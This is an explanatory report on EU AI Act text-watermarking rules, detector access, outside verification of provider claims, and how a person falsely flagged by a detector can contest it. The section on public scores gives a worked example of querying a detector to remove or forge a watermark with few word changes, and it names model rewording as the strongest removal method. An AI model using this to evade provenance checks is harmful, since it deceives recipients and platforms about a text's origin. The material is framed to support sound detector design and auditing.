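### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

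The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act shortly before that date. Tech Jack Solutions' *EU AI Act*, citing the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The delay did not extend to other transparency duties, such as those for deepfakes, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. An unmarked text from October 2026 could therefore have come lawfully from an older system.

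The practical details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts wrote and companies may choose to sign. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) dates the Code's publication to 10 June 2026, after two drafts. Nemecek and colleagues count about 190 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Signing does not prove that a company complies with the law.

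The final Code sets no maximum false-positive rate. It requires "low error rates" on samples that include both the provider's marked output and other content, and on texts of different lengths and kinds. A company could try to satisfy this wording with a rate of 1% or one in a million. On the hypothetical platform, the first rate would produce 99,000 false flags a day and the second about ten.

Even a published "error rate" could be ambiguous. If a detector makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked texts, its overall error rate is 1%. Its false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 20 mistakes were missed marked texts, to 2%, if all 20 were wrongly flagged unmarked texts. The Code's glossary mentions the false-positive rate as one possible breakdown, but the Code doesn't require companies to report it separately. The Code also applies the quality requirements to all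 of a company's marking techniques together, so a combined figure for documents that carry both signed metadata and a watermark could look good even if the text watermark is weak.

Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against internal ones. They may invite independent experts, and national market surveillance authorities can request their records and access to the detector. The Code requires companies to show how they arrived at their error rates to the authorities, but not to the public.

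The Code exempts passages shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking. It describes marking as possible at 200 tokens with "at least a basic level of reliability", without defining "basic", and anticipates a lower limit as methods improve. Nemecek and colleagues failed to detect most of the 200-token passages they had marked with the open-source SynthID-Text. The exemption covers most chat messages, although a test that pooled many of them could detect a mark. A provider may mark short answers anyway, because its software chooses the words before the length of the answer is known.

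The Code lets providers offer classifiers and other key-free methods, which it calls "forensic detection", only in addition to the mark, because it considers them not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements. It imposes no duties on a company that only sells a classifier to schools or platforms.

### Who may run the detector

Anthropic restricts its text detector to a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected businesses that are legally required to check their own Claude output can also use it for that purpose. The small manufacturer that received the suspicious email belongs to none of these groups, and neither does a freelance writer who wants to dispute a flag. Anthropic says it plans to expand access.

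Even an eligible researcher would need to know what settings were used to generate a test text. Anthropic warns that text from six older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or two related settings, which control how freely the model picks words. A measured detection rate means little unless the tester has recorded them.

Rijo reports that OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case. By contrast, anyone can upload an image, or since July an audio file, to the public tool described in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). For text, OpenAI writes that views about the benefits and responsible uses of watermarking are still developing. It plans to release its text watermark as open source, which would let outsiders test the method with their own keys but not with OpenAI's.

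Google has already released SynthID-Text in this way, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that no public tool can test the text watermark deployed in Gemini. For images, Google keeps the SynthID-Image networks private but lets anyone ask the Gemini app whether a picture carries its watermark.

European rules allow this difference between text and images. The Code normally requires a free public detector, but lets companies limit text detectors to verified experts until more reliable ones emerge. American rules cover text even less. CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp* notes that California requires large providers to offer detection tools and disclose the origin of generated images, video and audio, but not text.

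The Code requires free access for the experts it lists, without limits on the number of requests. With that access, a university with an archive of old letters could submit 300,000 of them. If the detector flagged none, that would support a false-positive rate below one in 100,000 for such letters under the provider's actual key. But the Code also encourages rate limits to protect against attacks, and a company could use those limits to make large tests impractical.

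Testing a commercial classifier requires no such permission. At the price Jabarian and Imas report for Pangram, running 300,000 short passages through it would cost about $480.

### The case that nobody can verify the claims

Nemecek and colleagues examined the dispute that followed Anthropic's announcement of its watermark in August 2026. Critics claimed the mark damaged Claude's output and secretly identified users. Some called it useless because it was easy to remove, while others called it inescapable. Anthropic replied that readers couldn't notice the mark and that it didn't affect quality or identify anyone. It also said the mark would survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

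The researchers sort these claims by the evidence needed to settle them. Anyone can inspect Claude's text for hidden characters, and such checks support Anthropic's denial that it contains any. To find out whether the mark harms Claude's writing, outsiders would need matched answers from the same model with and without the mark. No outside test can settle whether Anthropic gives each customer a separate key.

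Researchers can test the general method on open-weight models. Nemecek and colleagues generated marked and unmarked answers to 500 questions with each of two models, plus a second unmarked set to measure ordinary variation. The watermark changed the text's predictability by only 0.3%, and an AI judge showed almost no preference between marked and unmarked answers. On programming problems, the share of correct answers rose from 61.4% to 61.8% for one model and fell from 63.8% to 60.7% for the other. These results make large damage to Claude's prose unlikely, but they don't establish the watermark's effect on Claude, whose settings Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Anthropic could run the same experiment on Claude by switching the watermark off for a set of test answers.

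Nemecek and colleagues propose five requirements:

1. Providers release matched outputs with and without the watermark, and offer a detector that reports its score and thresholds.
2. They disclose the watermark's settings, including whether they switch it off for predictable text and for how much of their output.
3. Accredited auditors inspect the keys and the detector's calibration, with published error rates and a way to dispute results that doesn't depend on the provider alone.
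4. All providers use a common evaluation protocol and report results by language and type of content.
5. A common interface lets people submit a text to every provider's detector and receive scores with stated error rates.

A company could meet the first two requirements alone, but the others need an auditor, an agreed protocol and cooperation between competitors. On the fourth requirement, Nemecek and colleagues note that the AI Act lets the Commission impose common rules if the voluntary Code proves inadequate.

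Their central point is sound, but the Code contains more than they say. They write that it commits signatories to detection systems without specifying a protocol, audits or coordination. But the final Code requires tests across text lengths and kinds of content, gives authorities access to the records, and sets a deadline for making detectors work together. It still doesn't provide a common test, an accredited auditor or an independent body to decide disputes.

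### What a public score would give away

The best reason to restrict access to a detector is that people could use it to remove the watermark with very few changes. Suppose a fraudster has a 200-token email in which 140 tokens are green. A detector set to a 1% false-positive rate flags the email, because its threshold is 117 green tokens. For simplicity, this example assumes that replacing a word changes only that word's colour, and that the new word is green half the time.

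Without a detector, the fraudster has to replace words blindly. Each replacement lowers the green count by only 0.2 on average, so he needs about 120 replacements to bring the count down to 116. With a public score, he can test each replacement and keep only those that lower the score. About 35% of his attempts will succeed, so he needs roughly 70 queries and ends up with only 24 changed words.

He can also use the score to forge a mark. With an unmarked email that has 100 green tokens, he would need about 136 queries and 34 changed words to reach 134 green tokens, the threshold for a false-positive rate of one in a million. A detector that returns only yes or no gives him much less guidance, but he could still search around the threshold, as attackers could with the planned DVD detectors.

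This objection is much stronger against unlimited public access to scores than against the other proposals. A company can publish its false-positive rate, the number and kinds of texts it tested, and its threshold without letting anyone query the detector. Nemecek and colleagues add that disclosing the watermark's settings reveals nothing about the key. The most effective way to remove a watermark is to have another model reword the text, which requires neither the settings nor a detector.

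Researchers could also check calibration without seeing individual scores. They might submit 100,000 different human-written texts and receive only the number of p-values below 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. These counts should be at most about 1,000, 100 and 10 if the detector is calibrated. The provider would have to reject near-duplicates, because someone who submitted many copies of one email could infer its score from the totals. Outsiders would then get good evidence about false positives, and a fraudster would get hardly any help with a particular message.

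### Testing with a key that stays secret

Cryptographers have a standard tool for watermark tests like VOW's, in which the provider never sees the document. It is known as a verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function, and in its simplest form it works like this:

1. The provider chooses a secret key $k$ and publishes $g^k$, where $g$ is a publicly known element of a mathematical group. Nobody can feasibly calculate $k$ from this value, but the provider can't change $k$ later without others noticing.
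2. The user converts each token and the tokens before it into a group element $h$. She picks a random number $r$ and sends the provider $h^r$, which reveals nothing about the words.
3. The provider returns $(h^r)^k$, with a proof that it used the key behind the published value.
4. The user removes her random number by calculating $\left(h^{rk}\right)^{1/r} = h^k$. This result determines whether the token is green, and she counts the green tokens herself.

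A newspaper could then test a leaked document without giving the provider a copy, calculate the p-value and set its own threshold. Outsiders could measure the deployed key's false-positive rate on any texts they chose, and the provider couldn't secretly use a different key for a difficult customer.

The published value would also help with the dispute over tracking. If marked answers from a thousand accounts all matched the same key, the provider could not be tracking those customers by replacing that key with a different one for each account. It could still track them with a second, undisclosed mark, so an audit would remain useful.

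However, hiding the document makes attacks harder to stop. In this simple version, the user learns the colour of every token she asks about, which helps a forger even more than a total score does. The provider sees only random-looking values and can't tell whether someone has submitted 70 versions of the same email. It would have to limit the total number of queries or use a more complex method that reveals only the final count.

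Anyone could measure the error rate of a publicly checkable watermark, such as the one by Fairoze and colleagues, because checking it requires no queries to the provider. But a fraudster could also check as often as he liked whether his edits had removed the watermark.

### One place to check every provider

Someone who wants to know whether any major model wrote an email currently needs access to several detectors. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a standard way to send queries, build a shared detector, add a publicly readable "signpost" that identifies the right detector, or find a comparable solution.

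A shared detector would make comparisons much easier. An independent tester could send the same human-written texts to every provider and publish the false-positive rates side by side. But a shared detector would also need stricter thresholds, because every provider's key adds another chance of a false match.

A signpost could avoid most of this problem, because the checker would run only the detector it names. If 1% of unmarked texts appeared to carry a signpost by chance, and the named detector independently flagged 1% of those, the combined false-positive rate would be one in 10,000. In plain text, though, the signpost would have to be a pattern in the wording. This would leave the model fewer word choices for the main watermark, and a fraudster could remove the signpost or replace it with another company's.

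### When the flag is wrong

Someone accused because of a commercial classifier can buy the same product and run it on her older writing. Suppose the seller states a false-positive rate of 1%, but the tool flags six of thirty letters that she can prove she wrote before ChatGPT. At 95% confidence, its false-positive rate on her letters is between about 8% and 39%, so the seller's 1% doesn't apply to her. She needs to use the same version as her accuser and include every letter, not just those that help her case.

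Someone who disputes a finding based on Claude's or OpenAI's text watermark usually can't run the test herself. She could ask a journalist, a researcher or her university to apply for access, but repeating the test on the same text won't reveal a chance match, because the same key gives the same result. Nemecek and colleagues observe that she can challenge the finding only with tools the provider controls.

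She can still ask her accuser for the record of the test. Under the Code, anyone who runs a detector can download a digitally signed result with the time and a hash computed from the submitted text. If the hash doesn't match her letter, the accuser tested a different version. This record is especially important because providers normally have to delete the submitted text immediately after testing it.

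She should also ask for the p-value and the number of texts the accuser checked. If the p-value is 0.008 and her letter was one of 10,000, about 80 unmarked letters would score at least as high by chance. If the p-value is one in a billion, chance is not a plausible explanation. She would then need evidence that she had used a model only to translate the letter, had quoted marked text, or was the victim of a forgery. The Code does not require detectors to report a p-value, so her accuser may have only a yes-or-no result.

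Her expert can use the open-source code for Gemini's watermark to show how often the general method flags similar letters under random keys. That test could reveal a problem with repeated phrases, but it can't reproduce the result under Google's key.

If a platform suspends a user's account in the EU, the Digital Services Act generally entitles the user to a statement of reasons, including whether the platform used automated tools. Larger platforms must also offer a complaints procedure. The user can also report an error to the provider or the market surveillance authority. The authority can inspect the provider's test records, but that may not restore the account quickly.

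With a system like VOW, she could test the letter herself and see which words produced the match. If most of the excess green tokens came from her company's standard confidentiality notice, she could retest the letter without it and show the platform both results.
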